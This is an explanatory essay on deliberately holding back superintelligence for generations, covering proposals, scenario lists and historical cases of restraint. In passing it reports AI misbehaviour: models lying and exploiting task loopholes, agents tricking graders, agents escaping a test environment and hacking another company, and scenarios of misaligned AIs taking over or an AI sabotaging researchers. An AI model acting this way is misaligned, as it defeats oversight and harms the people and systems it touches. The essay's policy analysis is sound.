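# Durable deliberate restraint on advanced AI: worlds in which superintelligence is held back for generations

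## What durable restraint on AI means

Durable restraint on advanced AI is a possible future in which humanity could build AI far more capable than today's but chooses not to for a generation or longer. Governments might keep to that choice through a treaty or national laws, or people might come to see building such AI as disgraceful. Restraint conflicts with the declared plans of leading AI companies, which aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. It has supporters because many researchers think superintelligence could end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human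 extinction, if someone builds AI that can outperform humans at every task.

### Training, compute and alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) explains that engineers grow these systems from enormous quantities of data rather than writing them line by line like ordinary software. (Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban.) This process is called training. A program gives the system examples or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and slightly adjusts its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It repeats this an immense number of times. Running the finished system, to answer a question or write some code, is a separate step called inference. A government could therefore forbid new training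 and still let everyone run the models they already have.

Both steps use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second, running continuously at full efficiency, would need about 127 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need under five days, which is why frontier developers fill data centres that draw as much power as small cities. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and this algorithmic progress is much harder to observe from outside than a data centre.

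Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It is hard partly because engineers train AI systems rather than writing in their goals. They can test what a system does, but they cannot read its goals from its weights. Scher and colleagues point to models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. People can find and correct such faults in a weak system, but a misaligned superintelligence might be able to stop them from doing so.

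By late 2026 frontier systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said the length of coding task that AI can finish alone had grown exponentially for years, until the models became too good for the best-known test to measure. Frontier systems are also very good at breaking into computers. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 for that reason, and OpenAI's agents later escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nobody has built superintelligence, and AI has not fully taken over AI research. Progress might become very fast once it does, which Kokotajlo's median estimate put at the end of 2028.

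Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly, and the difference would matter in a law. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the word for systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the same institute, Hardin (2026) writes "most" instead. A system that beat every human at programming, law and medicine but failed at a fair number of ordinary mental tasks would meet Hardin's definition but not the statement's.

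### Three conditions

Restraint on a technology is durable when the technology is within reach, people choose to hold it back, and the restraint outlasts the people who began it, which takes about thirty years.

A technology is within reach if somebody with the money, the chips and the permission could build it in the foreseeable future. Whether superintelligence is within reach is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The loudest objection to it, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, was that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so there is nothing to slow down. If the objectors are right, a ban signed tomorrow would hold back nothing until superintelligence came within reach, and the years it lasted before then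 would not be evidence that people can restrain themselves. A ban that works would also prevent the one demonstration that could settle the dispute, which is somebody building superintelligence.

The choice to hold back is made by those who could otherwise build the technology or allow others to build it. They don't all have to agree. A small state that gives up its AI programme under threat of sanctions has little choice, but the states that threatened it have chosen restraint, so the world as a whole is still holding back deliberately.

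Thirty years is a rough figure for the last condition. By then, a minister who signed a treaty at fifty is eighty, and most of the officials, executives and scientists in charge have inherited the rule without having felt the alarm that produced it. A predecessor's commitment is harder for a government to keep than its own, and it can fail to do so within a few years. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In one that began with a US–Chinese slowdown already agreed in principle, the players restricted compute for a couple of years without making much progress on alignment. Then a new administration came in and lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought this had happened roughly twice. The exercises are weak evidence of what real governments would do, although those also change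 every few years.

Several other futures would resemble durable restraint because decades would pass without superintelligence. A short pause differs because the people who impose it expect to end it themselves. In a technical plateau, developers try to go further and cannot. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes capability plateaus among its five scenarios for the AI transition. A plateau needs no treaty, and it ends when someone finds a better method. In slow adoption, laboratories keep advancing, but hospitals and courts may take twenty years to absorb what the laboratories have already finished.

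A collapse stops advanced AI by removing the means to build it. Miotti notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, using machines from one company in the Netherlands, ASML. A war over Taiwan might therefore halt frontier AI for years without anyone deciding to stop it. If governments dismantled TSMC's factories on purpose, that would be restraint, and so would every later year in which they declined to rebuild them.

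### Three hard cases

Suppose governments forbid any AI more capable than the best of 2026, and everyone goes on using what exists. This counts as restraint because people forgo more capable AI. Most of the serious proposals take this form, and they would still allow a lot of change. Kokotajlo expects that even AI stuck at today's level would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. It is hard to define what stays frozen, because the same weights accomplish more when users run more copies of them or surround them with better software. A rule against new training could therefore let capability keep rising for years. The case counts as durable restraint if the freeze applies to what AI systems can do, whereas freezing only a particular set of weights would be a weaker restraint.

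A treaty with five-year terms that its parties renew for a century would count as durable restraint, even though each term is far shorter than thirty years, because the test is how long people actually hold back. One advantage over a permanent ban is that each generation decides afresh, whereas a ban with no end date can remain in force through inertia. The disadvantage is that the parties have nineteen occasions to stop. If every renewal had a 95% chance of going through, independently of the others, the treaty would reach its hundredth year only 38% of the time. At 99%, it would do so 83% of the time. Real renewals would not be independent, because a habit of renewing makes the next one easier and a slow build-up of pressure makes it harder, so these figures are only a rough guide to how reliable each generation would have to be.

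The last case is a ban enforced by a single powerful AI. Scott Alexander describes something close to this in *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about "AI 2040", a scenario he helped write. Around 2040 in the scenario, people give several AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, having become very confident that these AIs are aligned. Human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs need not rush to superintelligence. If they judge that they need until 2100 to be sure, Alexander would let them wait, because AIs with that much authority could prevent the cheating and treaty breakdowns that normally threaten a long delay.

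This might be the most durable arrangement anyone has described. It is restraint by choice only if people can still overrule the AI that enforces it, in which case the AI is an instrument, like an exceptionally good police force. Otherwise, one generation has chosen for all later ones, which fails the second condition however long the arrangement lasts. And if the enforcer is itself superintelligent, someone has already built what the ban forbids.

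### What can hold restraint up

Five kinds of support are available:

- Force: a state that starts building expects its rivals to sabotage or bomb its data centres.
- Law: a treaty or statute forbids the work, and inspectors and courts act on it.
- Belief: people think the work is wrong, in the extreme case because of a taboo, a shared norm that makes an act so unthinkable or disgraceful that most people never weigh its costs and benefits.
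- Lack of means: would-be builders cannot get the chips, the money or the knowledge.
- Lack of motive: nobody expects to gain enough from the technology to bother.

Lack of means or lack of motive meets the condition of choice only when people bring it about, for instance by controlling who may buy chips, or by meeting the demand for cures and cheap expertise with narrower AI tools. A chip shortage that nobody intended does not count. The actor Stephen Fry, whom Hardin quotes among the supporters of a prohibition, makes the argument from motive when he says that people can get the most from AI without pursuing superintelligence.

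### How long the proposals would last

Of the well-known proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called for the shortest halt. It asked all laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium, which is a legal or agreed halt to an activity, with or without an end date. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while other AI development continued. More than 31,000 people signed, but the laboratories went on training.

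"AI 2040" recommends a scenario in which AI development pauses for about five years. Development halts at the level of top human experts in 2035 and moves on towards superintelligence in 2040, according to the timeline in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Five years is the hoped-for length, and the halt may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Still, the plan does not aim for durable restraint. Axios' *First look* presented it as a way to slow superintelligence down, on the view that people cannot stave it off.

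The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, is harder to place because it has no duration. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". These are exit conditions, which must be met before a restriction ends. Bloomberg called the proposal a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports it, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

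How long such a prohibition lasted would depend on matters the signatories left open. They named no body to certify a scientific consensus and no level of public support that would count as buy-in. The wording also does not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition once both conditions hold. It could end within a few years if alignment turned out to be easy, or last a century if scientists stayed divided. In the second case, people who had signed up for a safety check would have created durable restraint without intending to.

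Some proposed restraints would last even longer. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". The longest proposals are permanent bans, such as the one in a bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

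No regime of any of these lengths exists. The Sanders bill is not law. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that the world cannot yet agree on a halt and then verify and enforce it, and that the political will is also missing (openparliament.ca). In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and added that the situation required practical solutions. The United States has voluntary reviews of new models before release, and in June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. These measures govern who may use finished models but do not stop companies from training new ones.

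## How lists of possible AI futures treat restraint

Physicists, philosophers and policy institutes have drawn up several lists of possible AI futures. Most of these lists have no entry for a world in which people keep choosing not to build superintelligence. Where something like it does appear, it is usually presented as a tyranny, a catastrophe or a stage on the way to something else.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

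The chief exception is a popular science book, *Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios for the next 10,000 years. In seven, people live with superintelligent machines or are killed by them. In an eighth, Self-destruction, humanity dies out before building any. In the remaining four, something holds superintelligence back.

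In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a worldwide surveillance state run by humans bans certain kinds of AI research. The state records every phone call, email, web search and card payment, tracks everyone through their phones and facial-recognition cameras, and uses machine learning far below human level to pick out troublemakers early. Tegmark thinks modern surveillance gives such a state a better chance of lasting than past totalitarian states, most of which collapsed. A former officer of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time, so adding one citizen meant dropping another. Nobody in particular rules the state in the scenario. People use the surveillance equipment to keep one another in check, nobody can change the rules, and the state lasts for many millennia. It has deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record, so most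 people do not know what they are missing.

Reversion works by destroying knowledge. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary with one line for each scenario, describes it as a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, which makes it sound voluntary. But in Tegmark's full story, an engineered pandemic cuts the world's population to about 100 million and kills everybody who knows any science. Robots controlled by an AI, Prometheus, then raze the cities, teach the survivors to farm with early medieval tools, and stop every attempt to write down or rebuild modern technology. Once the world has forgotten that technology, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus. No ban is needed after that, because nobody knows how to build what it would prohibit. Tegmark suggests this world could last more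 than a thousand years, but doubts it could last indefinitely. Either people would reinvent technology, or an asteroid or some other natural disaster would eventually kill them because they lacked the technology to survive it.

In Egalitarian Utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, the barrier to superintelligence is a lack of incentives. Robots make whatever anyone asks for, designs are free to copy, and a basic income covers any reasonable need, so there is hardly any point in trying to get rich. This barrier is weak. By Tegmark's own account, people in this society invent more than people do today because they can follow their curiosity, as Einstein did with relativity and Linus Torvalds did with Linux. Curiosity would surely lead some of them towards superintelligence. Tegmark remarks that *Manna* never explains why superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and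 he suspects that the arrangement is unstable. Vertebrane, a network that links people's brains through implants, might itself become superintelligent. Conn's line on the scenario mentions the abolition of property and the guaranteed income, but not the absence of superintelligence.

The Gatekeeper scenario addresses that instability. People build one superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent another, with as little interference as possible. (Tegmark credits the idea to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.) The AI starts by spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If some researchers persist, it tries to discourage them, then to distract them. As a last resort it sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories. People otherwise run their own affairs, and the AI would not stop them from causing great suffering or even going extinct. Critics could object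 that it blocks technological progress permanently. If settling other star systems takes superintelligence, the Gatekeeper might confine humanity to this one.

Informed people do not keep choosing restraint in any of these four worlds. Gatekeeper starts with somebody building a superintelligence. The farmers of Reversion have never heard of the technology, so they cannot refuse it, and the citizens of Egalitarian Utopia never face the decision. "1984" comes closest, since people impose the ban, but its founders decide for all later generations. Restraint in these worlds depends on force, lack of means or lack of motive. Tegmark has no scenario in which a treaty that free countries keep renewing, or a taboo that people sincerely hold, maintains it.

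### Erewhon and Dune

Novelists had already imagined restraint that rests on belief. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that once had machinery far more advanced than Victorian England's. A professor there had argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would in time supplant humanity. His view prevailed after a civil war, and the Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after a long dispute over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen liked. Centuries later they still treat the traveller's watch as a dangerous object. Butler was writing satire, but he saw that a ban needs a cutoff and that people will haggle over it to protect ordinary interests.

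Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against thinking machines. The revolt left behind a religious commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." By the time of the novel, the commandment has become a taboo. It is easier to keep because people called Mentats train from childhood to do the calculation and analysis that computers once did, which reduces the demand for thinking machines. The society is a feudal empire, and Herbert does not present it as an ideal.

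Both books are novels, so neither is evidence that a real ban would last ten thousand years. They do show that people have thought of barriers other than Tegmark's four.

### Restraint among the catastrophes

Philosophers who classify existential risks do have a place for restraint, and it is among the disasters. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined such a risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the outcomes into four classes:

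- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity, a form of life with much greater capacities.
- Shrieks: humanity does reach posthumanity, but in a form that realises only a sliver of the good it could have had.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

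A permanent ban on superintelligence looks most like a crunch. One of Bostrom's examples is a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, stops technological progress and uses surveillance to secure its rule. That world is close to Tegmark's "1984". But a ban that covers only superintelligence need not be a crunch, because people might still reach posthumanity in another way, such as by changing their own biology.

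In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced his earlier category of the crunch with permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. A civilisation that never built superintelligence would almost certainly fall short of that. Bostrom divided stagnation into collapse without recovery, repeated collapse, and plateauing, in which progress flattens out far below maturity. A permanent ban would count as a plateau, and so would a civilisation that tried to advance further and couldn't. Bostrom's purpose doesn't require separating the two, since the same potential goes unrealised in both. The difference matters a great deal to anyone studying restraint, because people who have chosen to stop can change their minds.

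Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three classes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Ord says a dystopia may be one that nobody wants, one that a few people force on the rest, or one that most people want because they are mistaken about what is good. A world that permanently bans superintelligence would be one of the last two kinds of dystopia, if it fits the classification at all. Ord does count the complete renunciation of technological progress as a dystopia.

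These classifications include only permanent losses. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counts even a worldwide dark age as an endurable risk if it eventually passes. A moratorium that ended after a hundred and fifty years would therefore not appear in them. They also cover only catastrophes, so they leave out restrained worlds that turn out well.

### Scenarios written for policymakers

The scenarios that think tanks write for governments cover a much shorter period. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The two main dimensions along which they vary are whether AI research done by AI brings rapid gains or progress levels off, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Neither dimension covers whether people decide to stop.

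In the slowest scenario, Plateau, AI progress slows for reasons that have little to do with deliberate choice. Developers run out of good training data, their AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose patience. Even then, the leading company bets on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run disappoints and an "AI winter" follows. In the other, it succeeds and the methods spread to rivals. A research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of attacks. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but companies may still train such models if they keep the weights private. The scenario ends in 2029, too soon to show restraint lasting a generation.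 Its plateau was due by late 2026 and has not arrived.

AI Pathways, a Foresight Institute project from early in the same wave of scenario writing, describes two futures that people often mention but seldom work out in detail. In one, the Tool AI Pathway, people can control powerful AI systems that have limited agency, meaning little capacity to pursue goals on their own. This is partial restraint, because people would keep improving AI while limiting its agency. Whether this also held back superintelligence would depend on how capable AI can become without agency.

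Only one of the policy lists has deliberate restraint as a main entry. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement that would postpone superintelligence for decades. In their preferred scenario, countries first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use it to impose a Halt, a global moratorium on frontier AI. The other scenarios are a US National Project, in which the American government races to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it; Light-Touch, in which companies carry on much as they do now; and Threat of Sabotage, in which rival states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario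 for four dangers, including bad lock-in, in which harmful conditions such as a stable world dictatorship become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and readers who think alignment is easy would fill in the first column differently. Although the Halt rates best, its listed drawbacks include "Not a complete strategy", the difficulty of bringing it about and the delay to AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher want it to last as long as necessary, which they say could be years, decades or centuries, and to end once humanity is justifiably confident that further development would not cause a catastrophe.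 They largely leave what to do in the meantime to the people living through it, though they suggest a single, cautious international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one possibility.

In Threat of Sabotage, states also restrain AI development, but by force and without needing an agreement. Each state must be able to see what its rivals are building and sabotage it before it gives them a decisive advantage. Laboratories therefore need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that foreign spies can't get in. Barnett and Scher call the scenario's stability ambiguous, and they think states might need so much coordination to maintain it that it would come to resemble the Off Switch.

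### Five possible reasons for the omission

The simplest explanation is that such lists cover only what happens after superintelligence is built, so worlds without it are outside their scope. Tegmark comes close to saying this. In the chapter before his scenarios, he assumes that people will create human-level AI, and he presents the scenarios as aftermaths of the race to do so. Yet his list has more worlds without superintelligence than any of the others. For the other lists, the explanation is an inference, and a poor one, because Bostrom's classes include nuclear war and engineered viruses, and the Centre for Future Generations and Barnett and Scher both begin with the AI of 2025. If an author does ask only what happens after superintelligence arrives, leaving out restraint is a decision about scope and gives no reason to think that restraint would fail. The danger is that readers will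 think the list is complete, which Tegmark warns them not to do. This explanation can be set aside, but the other four depend on claims about the world that could turn out to be true or false.

Perhaps authors leave restraint out because they believe that any technology that can be built will be. Bostrom has stated a version of this belief, the technological completion conjecture, though not as a reason for leaving anything off a list. Tegmark applies the idea to his Egalitarian Utopia scenario, where he expects "relentless technological progress" to produce superintelligence sooner or later. The Centre for Future Generations seems to share the belief, judging by its Plateau scenario, where developers stop only when they run out of data and money. To settle whether the belief is right, we would need to look in the historical record for important technologies that people had within reach but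 left alone for generations, and ask whether their reasons would apply to AI.

A stronger claim is that people may well try restraint but it always breaks down. Tegmark explicitly makes most of this claim. He argues that if some countries give up a transformative technology and others don't, those that defect will gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. He concludes that only a global totalitarian state could make people give up technology broadly, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the engineer K. Eric Drexler reached the same view. His example is the First Opium War. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans, and in 1839 they stood no chance against the British.

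The argument works against restraint that only some countries observe. It is weaker against restraint that all the major powers accept and can check, and the Chinese had no such agreement with the British to limit firearms. The argument is also in tension with Tegmark's previous chapter, where he imagines a world federation whose member nations have police but no armies. He thinks present technology would probably be enough to keep such a world stable, and a federation like that could presumably ban superintelligence without becoming "1984". Tegmark adds that today's population might be unable or unwilling to switch to it, so the disagreement is about the options between a loose treaty and a world government. It depends on whether parties to a treaty would have good reason to defect, how long comparable treaties have lasted, and how much surveillance this one would need.

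Barnett and Scher explicitly give a different reason for not treating restraint as a final outcome, which is that they see it as a means. They want the Halt because it gives people time to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and a plan for gaining time is incomplete without a plan for using it. Other authors may leave restraint out for the same reason, but that is an inference. The reasoning assumes that the Halt will end. Yet Barnett and Scher say that nobody has even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence, and if a Halt lasted three centuries, ten generations would know nothing else. So it matters what people would be waiting for, whether a science of alignment or wiser human beings, and whether there is reason to expect it to come.

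Finally, restraint may be missing from lists of good futures because people already consider it a failure. Bostrom and Ord explicitly class permanent stagnation and inescapable dystopia as failures in their definitions. Neither philosopher says this is why other writers leave restraint out. That explanation is an inference, although Tegmark's imagined critics of the Gatekeeper make the same complaint about lost potential. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent. As long as each generation can still lift a ban, humanity's potential is only unused, unless another disaster destroys humanity first. Whether restraint counts as a failure therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, how much good a civilisation could achieve without superintelligence, and whether people who had lived without it for centuries could still choose it.

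## Whether a technology that can be built will be built

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) presents the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless work on science and technology all but stops, people will gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices, so a ban on one design does not refute it if people reach the same ability by another route. "Possible" means consistent with physics and the available materials, however great the expense. The conjecture does not specify when a capability will be obtained. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for bombs, because a bomb can sit in a silo for decades, while a superintelligence might act on its own once somebody switches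 it on.

The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried. It would also be false if people could develop a technology but never did, even though research in general carried on. Permanent restraint on superintelligence in a world that kept doing other science would be such a case. Bostrom doubts that such cases occur, because he thinks better instruments and understanding eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. A world that gave up science altogether would not count against the conjecture, which applies only if research continues.

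The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the conjecture as a denial of path dependence, the idea that early choices and accidents determine which technologies people end up with. There is historical evidence for both sides. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day in 1876, which suggests that an invention comes once its ingredients exist, whoever makes it. But Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it only in 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. Sandberg accepts that path dependence matters for a while and takes the conjecture to mean that it eventually stops mattering. That is compatible with a delay of 170 years, so even if the conjecture is true, it does not rule out a century of restraint.

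### Four premises

The usual argument that somebody will always go ahead has four premises:

- Many actors could build the technology, and each decides independently.
- Some of them will always have a strong incentive to build it.
- The cost falls, so ever smaller groups can afford it.
- Time is unlimited, so anything with some chance of happening each year eventually happens.

If all four hold, restraint looks very unlikely to last. Suppose ten governments and companies could each build the technology, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all ten hold back for thirty years is about 5%.

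That figure assumes the ten are independent, and real actors seldom are. Governments copy one another's laws, scientists in different countries share a sense of what is respectable, and a state that starts building may provoke its rivals into stopping it. The premise that many actors could build the technology is also only partly true for now, because most AI chips are in American data centres and a few governments could stop most frontier work. It is becoming truer as chips spread. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose that power, reports that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that nobody knows how far they can spread before it is lost.

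Incentives depend on what a builder expects to happen. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that people could build a machine that spreads caviar on roads but have no economic incentive to. If an unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, it is just as useless to them, and they would build it only by mistake. That mistake would be easy to make, because developers disagree about the danger and less capable systems are profitable right up to the point where it begins. Barnett and Scher note that technologies people have held back often offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful, commercially and militarily, well before progress has to stop.

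One of the main reasons costs fall is that people keep building, which the premise about cost leaves out. Each doubling of nuclear capacity used to cut the cost of new plants by a steady fraction. Around 1970, regulation and public opposition began to slow construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs in the United States and France rose (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Restraint can therefore keep a technology expensive, though it would probably do this less well for AI, because people would go on improving chips and programming methods for other purposes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has historically fallen threefold a year, and some of that progress could continue under a ban on the largest models.

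Unlimited time guarantees that a technology will be built only if the yearly chance of building it does not shrink towards zero. A steady 1% a year gives a 37% chance of getting through a century without the technology and a 5% chance of getting through three. But suppose the chance starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth every year as abstaining becomes more habitual. The yearly chances then never add up to more than 20%, and the probability that nobody ever builds the technology is about 82%. Falling costs have the opposite effect because they raise the yearly chance. These calculations cannot show which effect would be stronger for AI.

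### Technologies that people left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases in which people delayed a technology, abandoned it or never built it. Maas says that many of the cases need much more investigation and that the ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Maas, includes some of the cases. Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early kind of internet.

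Maas concludes that people have held back more often than their rational interests would predict, and more often than their contemporaries expected. The number of cases may also be higher than the list suggests, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the weapons nobody built. That is plausible, but the list cannot show how common restraint is, because Maas looked specifically for restraint and there is no matching count of the technologies that people wanted and built. Quite a few entries also do not involve a deliberate choice. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it.

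Grace thinks people commonly slow down valuable technologies over safety or ethics, and gives examples including genetically modified food, fracking and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argues that the economic incentive to develop a technology is weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed some 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin also supports the opposite view, because the delay, though shocking, lasted only eleven years and the drug was then developed.

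Researchers at AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, have tried to be stricter. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case qualifies only if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

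| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet with aerosols | Global organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | 1974 |

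Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the three studies, thinks social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where regulators enforced them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would lose its standing with doctors and might not survive. Regulators also have more reason to refuse than to approve, because the public blames them for approving something harmful and hardly notices when they refuse something good. But the restraint was incomplete, since researchers ran at least sixty challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

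Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to release COVID-19 vaccines sooner. Releasing them two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more money. The profit available to anyone might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies have less financial reason to hesitate, since they can charge for most of what they build.

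### Choice or poor engineering

A sceptic will say that people left many of these technologies alone because they did not work well enough or cost too much. The electric car is the disputed example. In the early 1900s it held as large a share of the American market as the petrol car. Maas attributes its decline to culture, saying that drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and dreamed of touring. Critics think the batteries are a far more likely cause. A car with a short range is unsuitable for touring, whatever its image, and electric cars returned only after batteries had improved enormously.

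Defenders of the cultural explanation answer that the two causes reinforced each other. Short range helped make electric cars seem feminine, and once buyers had turned away, there was less money for improving batteries. This is a fair point about path dependence, but the electric car is still not a case of restraint, because nobody decided that the world would be better off without it.

Maas replies more generally that hindsight misleads people. When a state drops a promising weapon, later observers assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have worked. Maas finds that states sometimes had quite different reasons at the time, including treaty commitments, public pressure and feuds between institutions. But Maas grants that in some cases officials did think the technology unworkable or too expensive.

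Nuclear power stands up to the objection best. France built many reactors while Italy banned them, so Italy clearly rejected a technology that worked. But the proof that Italy had a choice is that France went ahead, so the world as a whole did not hold back. If every country had refused, a sceptic could still argue that reactors would never have been economical. The same doubt applies to any worldwide restraint unless people used the technology on a large scale before giving it up. For decades, English-speaking writers thought Japan had done this with guns.

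### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, described in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) how Japan abandoned guns. Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese gunsmiths copied and soon improved them, and someone devised a cover that let soldiers fire in the rain. By 1575, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had prevailed over swords, and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's. After 1637, the Japanese gave up guns for over two hundred years, until Commodore Perry arrived with American warships.

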